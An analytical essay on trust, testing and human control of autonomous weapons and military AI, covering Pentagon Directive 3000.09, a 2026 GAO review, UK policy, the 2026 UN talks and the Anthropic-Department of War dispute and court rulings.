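Neither side has tested its predictions on people living under such a force. Simpson granted for the sake of argument that winning over civilians helps to defeat insurgents, but noted that one scholar had found very little evidence for it. His objection was also narrower than a moral ban. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016) defends the use of such weapons in war as morally permissible.

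The shopkeeper would want to know how the drone ranks her life against the convoy's schedule. Lyons and colleagues' proposals would give that information to designers, testers and users, but not to her. If an army announced that its drones never fire at a car that stops 200 metres away, she could drive to work more safely, but insurgents could also use the announcement and park a car bomb 200 metres from the road.

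## How do armed forces write trust into policy, and do they follow it?

Armed forces mostly turn trust into rules about how to test a system, how to train its users and who must approve it. The best evidence on whether they follow these rules comes from the United States, where compliance is uneven. Since January 2026, the Pentagon's leaders have placed more emphasis on speed. The policy documents usually concern the trust of soldiers, allies and the public at home, and barely mention the trust of someone like the shopkeeper.

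### Calibrated trust in the US Air Force

Research on calibrated trust shaped the Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), which describes how American airmen might work with autonomous systems over the following 30 years. Its goal is "informed trust", which means "an accurate assessment of when and how much autonomy should be employed" and of when to intervene.

Here, trust means the airman's trust in the system she is using, and much of her evidence should come from its displays. They should help her judge whether the system is getting good data and whether its programmers prepared it for the situation. An overall reliability figure isn't enough, because she needs to know how well the system does a particular task in particular conditions. Lee and See called this specificity.

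The airman usually decides when to switch the system on, with exceptions such as when she is unconscious or an incoming missile leaves her no time. Trust is one of five things that affect her decision, along with whether she can check the system's work as it happens, how much harm a mistake would do, how badly she needs the system, and how easily she can work with it. A pilot under fire might therefore sensibly use a system she only partly trusts.

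*Autonomous Horizons* also says that a pilot and an autopilot can stop sharing a goal during a flight. This happens, for example, if the pilot decides to abandon a landing while the autopilot is still landing the plane. Each therefore has to keep track of the other's current goal.

Software that recommends decisions can mislead people when it is wrong. The Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist says programs work much better when they criticise a decision after a person has made it. A targeting program like this might wait for an officer to propose the building in Minab, then point out that the file on it was more than ten years old.

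This was good advice, but nobody had to take it. The document carries a notice that its views are not necessarily Air Force policy.

### Testing and approval under Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines autonomous weapons and sets the binding American rules for them. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Developers must show in realistic tests that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get instructions from an operator. If the weapon changes, for instance because its software keeps learning, testers must retest it.

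Other rules protect the operator's ability to judge the machine. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the weapon's status, and switch its functions on and off. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle loses its radio link, it must not start choosing its own targets.

However, the directive sets no maximum failure rate. It requires developers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but leaves officials to decide how much evidence is enough, so they could accept 300 trials without a failure or insist on 3,000.

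Senior Pentagon officials have to approve most new autonomous weapons twice. The heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff decide whether formal development can begin. Later, the heads of policy and acquisition and the vice chairman decide whether the weapon can enter service. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review, and neither do supervised weapons, such as the Phalanx, that defend a ship or base against sudden attacks.

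Because of the exemption, a weapon's category can determine whether it needs senior approval, and the category can be unclear. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks, it is uncertain whether they are still attacking a group that a person selected. How officials answer that question would determine whether a swarm designed to do this needs senior approval.

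The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is also vague. Tan reports that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. That is reasonable, since a gun defending a ship in mid-ocean needs less supervision than a drone over a town. But the vagueness makes it hard for an outsider to show that the Pentagon has broken the rule.

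Outsiders know little about how the reviews turn out. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon was staying quiet about them. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since passed legislation on notification of waivers, according to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

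Officials sometimes misdescribe the directive. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive doesn't require a human in the loop, so members of the public who believe the official will be trusting a safeguard that doesn't exist.

#### Has the directive changed?

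The Pentagon's January 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems still seems to apply, although the White House deadline for updating it passed on 3 September 2026. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), which reproduces the Pentagon's announcement of the 2023 revision, describes the core of the 2012 policy as unchanged.

The next version will have to follow the White House memorandum, which requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues "a given set of objectives". This resembles the shared goals in the definition of trust, except that whoever steers the system sets the objectives. Controllability, the ability to monitor and correct a system, is close to human oversight.

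The memorandum also requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision schedule. Annual reviews could keep the rules up to date with the technology, but they also give each administration a regular chance to loosen them.

Congress may also change the rules. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would require weapons to let operators intervene or end an attack, and to keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. Such records would fill one of the worst gaps in the evidence by letting investigators compare what a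 weapon did with what its testers had expected.

The House Armed Services Committee wants to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive could then cover advisory software like Maven.

### Responsible AI and dependable AI

In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles requiring AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense, Kathleen Hicks, issued a memo with six "tenets" for putting them into practice. One tenet, "warfighter trust", calls for training, testing, real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence, and feedback from users. The rest cover governance, how the Pentagon develops and buys AI, its requirements, its workforce, and cooperation with allies and other partners.

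A 2022 plan broke the tenets into 64 tasks. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office gives guidance, while the services and agencies do most of the work, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The tenets are weaker than the directive. Alissa Czyz, who led the review, told NPR that they are "a memo" rather than a department instruction (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

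The 2022 plan treats trust partly as a way to get soldiers to use AI. In the GAO review's summary, responsible AI builds trust, which overcomes uncertainty and hesitancy and so speeds adoption. Overcoming hesitancy helps when soldiers are refusing a good system, but they are right to hesitate over a bad one. If officials judge a programme by adoption, they will count every refusal as a failure. Officials who want calibrated trust should also record how often soldiers correctly declined to use a system.

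Britain's main policy is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. "Dependable" is a good word because it describes the system rather than people's attitude to it. The policy applies five ethical principles the ministry adopted in 2022, including reliability and human understanding of AI systems. Project teams must assess ethical risks and gather evidence throughout a system's life. Each major defence organisation appoints a senior officer responsible for AI, and riskier projects need more senior approval, which may come from ministers.

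According to *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024), the British Army distinguished three kinds of trust it wants in a 2020 document: soldiers' trust in machines, military regulators' trust in soldiers, and society's trust in the regulators. The division is useful because the public can't inspect a drone's software and has to rely on somebody who can. This arrangement works only if the regulators are willing to reject a system.

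The ministry also wants "justified trust", earned by demonstrating that its systems are trustworthy. This is close to what Jacovi and colleagues call warranted trust. But the ministry also wants to "be seen to be ethical", which it could achieve through publicity without changing the weapons. It seems to have published much less about how individual projects have fared under JSP 936 than about the rules themselves, so it is hard to tell which aim has more influence on the projects.

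### What auditors found in ten Pentagon AI projects

The accountability office published its review on 14 October 2026. It surveyed ten officials, each involved in a different AI project. The projects included software that recognises targets automatically, processes surveillance or helps with tactical decisions. NPR reported the main results:

- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.
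- Four said the requirements for their project were not aligned with the responsible AI tenets.
- Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use.

The first result is probably the least worrying, because almost any military system carries risks and a team that has found some can address them. It would be more useful to know whether the other four teams looked for risks and found none, or never looked.

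The second result is more serious, because requirements determine what developers have to build and what testers have to check. If a target-recognition program isn't required to report its confidence, for example, a developer has little reason to add that feature, and a tester may not notice it is missing.

The third result bears most directly on trust, because soldiers may go on trusting a system that no longer deserves it if nobody monitors the system after its tests go out of date. But a project still in development may not have a monitoring plan yet, and Czyz said some of the ten projects were at an early stage. Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.

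Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. Even if the auditors had chosen their ten at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The answers also come from officials describing their own projects, and they might not want to tell an auditor that they ignore the guidelines.

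The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which helps to teach these guidelines, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the auditors thought it was unlikely to fill the others. Even if those three people did nothing else, they would have less than two working days a year for each of the 378 uses. The division isn't supposed to inspect every project, since the services do most of that work, but officials on the surveyed projects said that more access to expertise would help them follow the guidelines.

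The Pentagon agreed to fill staffing gaps and to define more clearly how its forum for responsible AI should work. It had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after the review came out.

### Is moving too slowly the greater risk?

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, issued a strategy to make the military an "AI-first" force. It set new timelines for developing AI and told the department to measure how AI affects its missions. It also changed the meaning of responsible AI, which, according to the GAO review, now involves using models whose suppliers don't restrict lawful military uses. This issue soon led to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The 2021 tenets were mainly about testing, training and oversight. The new requirement is about the supplier's terms, so a model could meet it and still mistake civilian buildings for military ones.

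Hegseth defended the emphasis on speed in a speech that month. He complained about committees that take months or years to act, and argued that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He presumably used "alignment" to mean how closely an AI system does what people want.

The case for this view is strong. Suppose 100 enemy drones attack a base every month and the gun crews stop 60 of them. A new automatic gun would stop 80 now, or 90 after another year of development. If the army waits the year, 480 drones will get through, compared with 240 if it installs the gun now. The army could also keep improving the gun while using it, and would learn more from real attacks than from a test range. Each month of delay leads to more deaths, but they are easy to overlook because no investigator will blame them on the lack of an approval.

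But the calculation leaves out the gun's mistakes. Suppose 500 friendly aircraft fly past each month. If the gun fires at one in 1,000 of them, it will attack six a year, but if it fires at one in 100,000, it will attack about one every 17 years. Installing it early would be a much better decision at the lower rate. The army can't tell which is right without testing, and hurried testing may not provide the error rate that Hegseth's comparison needs.

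Rushing a system into service may also fail to save time, because early failures have a lasting effect on trust. Soldiers who get a bad first version might not use a much better second one.

Hegseth complained about committees, and the Pentagon could speed up their reviews without cutting any tests, since three officials can read the same results in a week or in six months. But the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut funding for the office that oversees operational testing by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate committee's bill would give the same office the extra job of checking that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt, which would be difficult with a third of the money.

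#### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. It would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026).

The team setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command plans to propose a commander to the president by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act. The Senate committee recommended a command for robotics and autonomous systems in June, so the idea has some support there.

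The command's approved mission is to work with industry to build unmanned systems quickly and cheaply, adapt them, and win "the cost exchange". Winning the cost exchange means making the enemy spend more on each attack or defence than the United States does. The one-sentence mission statement doesn't mention reliability or testing, though the directive would presumably still apply to the command's weapons. But a headquarters that has to deliver large numbers of cheap drones will have a strong incentive to see testers as an obstacle.

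The command could also help soldiers understand autonomous systems better. Under the memo, the services were to receive direction on career fields for robotics by 4 December. A soldier who works with the same kind of drone for years has more chance to learn its faults than one who uses it for a single deployment. Such career fields would bring the Pentagon a little closer to the specialist handlers that Roff and Danks proposed.

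### Does talk of trust displace questions about how armies use weapons?

*Trusting technology to wage war* studies American, British and Australian defence documents and concludes that armed forces use the language of trust to help them adopt autonomous systems. The documents focus on how to make these systems trustworthy and leave out the political questions of whom armed forces will use them against and for what purpose.

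Much of the article's evidence concerns what the documents assume. The Australian Army, for example, describes a development path that ends in "Trusted Autonomy", as though any autonomous system it bought would be trusted. American naval advisers wrote in 2017 that rivals were almost certainly willing to accept less trust in new systems than the United States was. Such contrasts portray democracies as responsible users of weapons that their enemies would misuse. Readers may worry more about the enemy's weapons than about where their own government will send its drones.

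Ethical objections are pointless if they can never impede a project, so this criticism applies especially well to one line in a British strategy. It describes the "immediate challenge" as making sure that ethical issues and questions of trust don't impede the ministry's legitimate and responsible development of AI.

The article also refers to Israel's use of AI systems in Gaza. If auditors proved that such a system correctly identified members of an armed group 99 times in 100, people would know something important about its mistakes. They still wouldn't know whether Israel should bomb those members in their homes, or how many of their neighbours it may kill in doing so.

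However, the article acknowledges that it doesn't show the language of trust has changed any decision. Governments might have ignored the political questions anyway. Many of the documents are also manuals or technical strategies, where one wouldn't expect a debate about whether to fight a particular war.

Armed forces can reply that they need a workable standard for fielding equipment. An officer deciding whether to issue 400 drones has to know whether they work, and can't wait until everyone agrees about foreign policy. Armies test rifles for jamming without asking whether the next war will be just, which is a question for elected governments to answer. If the Pentagon dropped its requirements for trustworthy systems, its weapons would probably kill more people by mistake, and its wars would be no more just.

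This is a good defence of having a standard, but testing and use are less separate than it suggests. The share of a drone's attacks that are mistakes depends on how many of the objects around it are hostile, so an officer can't know whether it is reliable enough without knowing where and against whom the army will use it. The directive's reviewers could require that information before approving a weapon, and refuse to let a commander take a drone tested in an empty desert into a crowded town.

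The purpose of the war is different, because no test result is relevant to it. A drone that attacks only enemy soldiers will do so just as accurately for an invader as for a country defending itself.

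## Can trust in a weapon replace human control over it?

Trust in a weapon can only partly replace human control over it. Good evidence that a weapon is reliable can justify supervising its attacks less closely, but some objections to autonomous weapons have little to do with how often they fail. In 2026 governments argued about this at the UN, and the AI company Anthropic argued about it with the US Department of War.

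### Engineers talk about trust, and regulators about control

McFarland observes that engineers describe the relationship between soldiers and military AI in terms of trust, while lawyers and diplomats describe it in terms of control. Engineers want trustworthy systems and users who trust them the right amount. Anyone who speaks of trust already accepts that users will be somewhat unsure what a system will do. Lawyers and diplomats want people to be able to guide a weapon's behaviour reliably, and hardly anyone in the UN talks suggests relying on trust instead. When critics warn that people will lose control of AI weapons, governments reply that people will keep it.

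People can have some control over a weapon without steering it. In 2021 the chair of the UN expert group listed what rules on human control could cover, including where a weapon operates, how long it acts, how predictable it must be, how well its operators understand it and whether someone can switch it off. A crew that launches a drone without a radio link can decide how much fuel it carries and where it starts, but can't switch it off after launch.

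Research on organisations offers two accounts of how trust relates to control. In the first, trust replaces control, so a manager who trusts an employee more can check his work less. In the second, trust and control support each other. For example, a manager who checks an employee's early work learns what he does well, which gives her better grounds for trusting him later. McFarland applies these accounts to machines cautiously, because the research is about people.

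Trust does replace control in practice, since operators of the simulated pasteurisation plant checked the automation less once they trusted it. Checking less can be sensible. Suppose an automatic gun would make 10 mistakes in 10,000 attacks, and a supervisor stops half of them, so 5 get through. Engineers then improve the gun until it would make only 1 mistake in 10,000. The supervisor, who now almost never sees an error, grows inattentive and stops only a tenth of them, so on average 0.9 get through. The people near the gun are safer even though the supervision is much worse.

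That calculation treats mistakes as separate events. If a whole fleet of drones with the same software misread the light one morning, a supervisor could prevent hundreds of mistaken attacks by recalling the fleet after the first one. Armies therefore have good reason to keep a way to stop even a very reliable weapon.

An army can also use human control to gather evidence about whether to trust a weapon, by approving every attack at first and recording what the weapon would have done alone.

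McFarland notes that existing law has almost no rules about how people must relate to their weapons, and proposes that new law set limits on what a weapon may do without interfering more than necessary in how engineers meet them. Under this proposal, engineers should then make sure that operators never need to trust the weapon beyond those limits.

Suppose the law required a drone to stay inside a circle five kilometres wide and to stop after an hour. Operators could trust the drone to choose its route inside the circle, but they shouldn't have to trust its judgement about whether to leave. Engineers might therefore add a separate device that cuts the engine at the boundary. Operators would still have to trust that device, which can fail if, for instance, an enemy jams its satellite signal. But testers can examine a simple cut-off much more thoroughly than a neural network that recognises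 tanks.

The proposal works less well for the most important limit, the ban on attacking civilians. No simple device can enforce it, because someone or something must decide whether a man with a shovel is a farmer or a soldier digging a trench, and the operators have handed that task to the weapon. McFarland recognises part of the difficulty, and wants lawmakers to state limits in terms that suit the way people trust machines. Limits on time or area suit it well, but engineers can build very little from the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

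### Would a more reliable weapon satisfy the critics?

Campaigners and many governments demand *meaningful human control*, which means that people keep real influence over each use of force. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has asked governments to ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users can't adequately predict, and those that target people. It would allow other autonomous weapons if their targets, area and duration of use were limited and a person supervised them.

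Better engineering could satisfy the request about prediction, because the ban would no longer cover a weapon whose users understood its effects well enough. The request about targeting people would still apply, however well the weapon worked.

The best argument for binding rules is that outsiders can't check an army's claims about reliability. If a government announces that its drones mistake a civilian for a soldier only once in 10,000 encounters, people across the border have to take its word, because the test results are secret. A treaty would at least give them a standard that didn't depend on those results, and it would bind every army, however carefully it tests. Inspectors would still struggle to enforce it, since identical missiles can be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on their orders.

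Governments that oppose a treaty point out that the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. They can add that a new ban would mostly restrain the countries most likely to obey it. Both points have some merit. But existing law doesn't specify how much evidence an army needs before it launches a weapon it can't recall, so an army can run 300 tests, launch the weapon, and sincerely believe it is obeying the law.

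In *Trust in AI*, published by the RUSI think tank, Balis and O'Neill (2022) argue that insisting on meaningful human control is no longer adequate, because AI will contribute to a wide range of command work, most of it less alarming to the public than "killer robots". If software has filtered the reports, ranked the threats and drafted the plan, an officer who approves the final strike controls only the last of many steps. They write that more oversight of the technology won't prevent people from misusing it by accident, let alone on purpose.

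Their remedy consists mostly of changes to people and institutions. Commanders need enough training to challenge an AI system as well as work with it, and armed forces need to rethink careers, decision-making and even the size and location of headquarters. The Minab case supports this view. The staff who expected Maven to flag old records needed to know what Maven did, and they wouldn't have learned that from another approval by an officer looking at the same records.

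But Balis and O'Neill treat human control as a way of creating confidence, and the Red Cross wants human control even where people are already confident. Balis and O'Neill's paper is about military decision-making and deliberately leaves aside the legal and ethical questions, so it gives little support to anyone who wants to release an unsupervised weapon. They think people have to trust an AI system's purpose, the data that goes into it, and the organisation around it, as well as its reliability.

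The engineer Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, went further towards replacing control in 2019, when she proposed "meaningful human certification" instead of meaningful human control. People would decide whether a weapon was good enough before it entered service, rather than rely on someone to supervise each use. The Patriot crews are good evidence for this view, because they had about a minute to catch an error that testers had years to fix.

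Air passengers accept a similar arrangement, in which regulators approve an autopilot once and don't watch each landing. But American regulators also certified the 737 Max before its two fatal crashes. A certificate is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and the next software update may make it out of date. Of all these positions, hers is the easiest to satisfy with better reliability, because a weapon that passes demanding enough tests meets her condition.

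Greater reliability does little to answer Robert Sparrow's objection. He argues that letting machines choose targets may fail to respect the humanity of the enemy. On this view, an attacker owes the person he kills some recognition as a person, even in war. If a commander launches a drone in the morning and it selects a particular man as its target in the afternoon, no human has considered whether that man should die.

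A critic can reply that this is also true of artillery, which kills whoever is under the shell. Sparrow acknowledges the difficulty and says his argument is strongest if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a tool, then whether using it is disrespectful depends largely on convention, as with the treatment of corpses. That makes the objection weaker than it first sounds, though conventions can matter a great deal to the people who live by them. Halving the drone's error rate wouldn't answer the objection, because it applies even when the drone hits the intended target.

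### The UN talks in 2026

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the report that the UN expert group adopted in September heavily watered down, and blames Russia and the United States for gradually weakening the text. The report went to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva in November. The conference could have opened treaty negotiations.

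The UN arms conference did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Under the consensus rule of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, any of the 128 member states can block a decision. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding agreement, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covered the weapons.

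Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the text was weakened. Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. On Thursday evening all its main terms were in square brackets, which diplomats use for wording they haven't agreed on. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone present seemed to understand. At about two on Saturday morning the draft proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both had been removed.

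Under the final text, the expert group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide afterwards whether the instrument will be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, and his foreign ministry called this a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, Jurist reports.

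Thöni's description is defensible, since the group previously had no instruction to draft a whole instrument. But the United States and Russia can each still block a binding result, and Løvold thinks governments that want one will have to pursue it elsewhere. Until there is one, mainly the existing law of war and each country's own policy will limit autonomous weapons, and civilians who want more protection than those provide will have to trust the army that launches the weapon.

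### Anthropic's two restrictions

Anthropic tried to add its own limits on military use of its language model, Claude, which American intelligence and defence agencies had used since 2024. Its terms for military users allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Department of Defense nevertheless gave Anthropic a security clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

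Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the contractual restrictions and couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do. In McFarland's terms, the clause gave the company no control, so Anthropic had to trust the department to comply.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told the company's executives that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that their concerns were "understandable". He gave them until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If they refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might use a law on defence production to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

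Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February, writing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He meant weapons that take people out of the loop entirely, which would exclude a gun supervised by a sailor.

This is a claim about facts, and it could become false. Amodei limited it to today's systems and thought fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence. He also wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, and that the department hadn't accepted.

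Amodei's second claim was that without proper oversight, such weapons "cannot be relied upon to exercise the critical judgment" that trained troops show every day. He added that the necessary guardrails don't exist yet. This claim differs from his first, although the word "relied" makes them sound alike, because a drone could identify enemy soldiers almost perfectly and still fail to recognise that they had started to surrender or that the order to attack them was illegal.

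Testers can check part of the second claim by staging a surrender and seeing what the drone does. Oversight depends instead on who gives the orders, who examines the records and who can stop the weapon. Engineers could raise a model's accuracy from 99% to 99.99% without providing any oversight.

It is not quite clear what oversight Amodei had in mind. If he meant a person who can stop each attack, a fully autonomous weapon, as he defines it, could never have that oversight. He more likely meant rules and checks around the weapon, since he thinks armies may need such weapons one day.

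Reliability could even increase one of the dangers that worry Amodei. In an essay that January, he had discussed autonomous weapons and surveillance together and called for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Soldiers can refuse an order to fire on protesters, so a government planning to give that order would want drones that carry out instructions every time.

### The department's case for "any lawful use"

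Hegseth had already ordered the department, in January, to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. The main argument for this wording is that the government should decide how the military uses AI, because voters can remove a president who misuses weapons but not a company's executives. In April, after an early court decision in the government's favour, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that "operational control" belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Amodei accepted much of this argument, writing that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

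Another argument against suppliers' restrictions is practical. A command centre might use software from five suppliers, each with its own list of forbidden uses, and nobody could check five contracts with a missile a minute away. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, declared in court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. If they did say this, he had good reason to find it unworkable. Rita Lin, the judge in the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage policy.

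The department's lawyer also told an appeals court in May that the software could contain "red line" limits the government didn't know about, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic denied that it could alter its tools without the military's permission.

The argument about who decides is persuasive, but it doesn't address Amodei's claim about reliability. A government can have the right to choose a weapon and still choose one that doesn't work. "Lawful" is also a loose limit, because neither the law of war nor the Pentagon's directive sets a maximum failure rate, and the Pentagon can rewrite its directive.

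Anthropic's restriction was also a rather crude safety measure. As the court describes it, the clause banned a whole category of use, so it would treat a drone that attacks empty vehicles in a desert the same as one that hunts people in a town. A clause that allowed particular uses once a weapon had passed agreed tests would have matched Amodei's reasoning better.

### What the courts decided

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for departments such as Hegseth's. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He made the supply chain designation formal on 3 March, based largely on a four-page memo by Michael. Anthropic sued on 9 March, in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws.

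In the California case, the government eventually conceded that Anthropic's models posed no greater security risk than any other "black box" AI. Lin wrote that the remaining issue was "trust". Government lawyers argued that the company had become increasingly hostile in the press and that the department therefore couldn't trust it to protect the integrity of its models.

This is trust in a supplier rather than in a machine, though the two are hard to separate. Balis and O'Neill noted in 2022 that with more mature uses of AI, people are likely to place their trust in the provider as well as the system. A department that replaces its model every few months depends on whoever trains the next one. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, Hegseth praised Anthropic's ability but doubted its integrity and its goodwill towards the department.

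The evidence for these doubts was thin, though such doubts can be reasonable. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company can't access, change or shut down a model once the department has it. Michael also cited an executive's questions about Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei had already told the department that he had no objection to that use. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about a possible contract that "we are very close here".

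On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She also set aside the designation because the law behind it concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. She accepted that the department was free to buy its AI elsewhere.

Anthropic lost the other case a month later, on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its use, even with good intentions. Anthropic had no remote switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour each time it trained a new version, and the department couldn't keep using an old one for ever.

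Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the other verbs in the law, such as "sabotage", and concluded that the word didn't apply to a contractor that openly enforces limits on the use of its product. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings rest on different definitions, so both can be right, and the second designation remains in force. In September, officials expected to have all classified work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*), and a bipartisan group of 17 former officials backed the request. On 20 November, Morse predicted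 that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). As of early December, the court does not seem to have decided.

Neither court ruled on whether Claude could safely choose targets. But at the hearing in May, two of the appeals judges raised a concern close to Amodei's, as a reason to let the department exclude Anthropic. Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", and Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government reported. If unpredictability makes a model risky inside an information system, it is a much stronger reason not to let a model choose whom to kill. That reason applies equally to the models that replace Claude.

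### What evidence would answer the reliability objection?

Amodei's statement doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate, so neither side could have known when the department had met his objection. A useful test would start with a specific use and a failure rate that both sides accept beforehand. For example, they might require that a drone attack no more than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles in one stretch of desert.

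Testers would have to run the trials on the whole weapon, because a language model that reasons well about a written description of a lorry may do badly with a blurred picture from a cheap camera.

They should also give trained soldiers the same pictures and the same few seconds to decide. If the soldiers attack 1 civilian vehicle in 200 and the drone attacks 1 in 1,000, insisting on soldiers would lead to more deaths in that desert. If the soldiers attack only 1 in 5,000, the drone is the worse choice even though it has met the agreed number. A fair comparison would include the soldiers' other advantages, such as being able to ask for a second look.

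Passing the trials would resolve the reliability objection only for the use and software version tested. It would not address the claim about oversight, because a weapon can pass every trial even if nobody keeps records of what it attacks.

Neither side seems to have published such results. Models have improved a great deal since February, so both Amodei's claim and the department's confidence need new evidence.

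### Who should judge the evidence?

The supplier knows how it trained the model and which mistakes the model tends to make. In January Amodei told the department that his proposals came from understanding Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and he didn't question the department's expertise in running operations. But Anthropic can't see how the military uses Claude or what a particular battlefield looks like. Suppliers also want sales, and although Anthropic gave up a large customer over this, a company competing for the same contract has a strong motive to judge its own model reliable enough.

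The department knows the missions and holds the secret data, and it already does some of the testing. Before it approves a new version of Claude, it and outside cloud companies give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with people's. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. They are a reasonable start, though prompts can't show how a weapon will behave. More importantly, officials who want a weapon quickly shouldn't also decide whether it has passed.

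Judges are poorly placed to decide whether a weapon is reliable enough. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation of Anthropic, it was reluctant to engage in "judicial management" of how the Department of War obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Courts can decide whether officials followed the law, but the law doesn't set an acceptable failure rate. The UN expert group has no laboratory to test weapons, and any member could block a finding against its own weapon.

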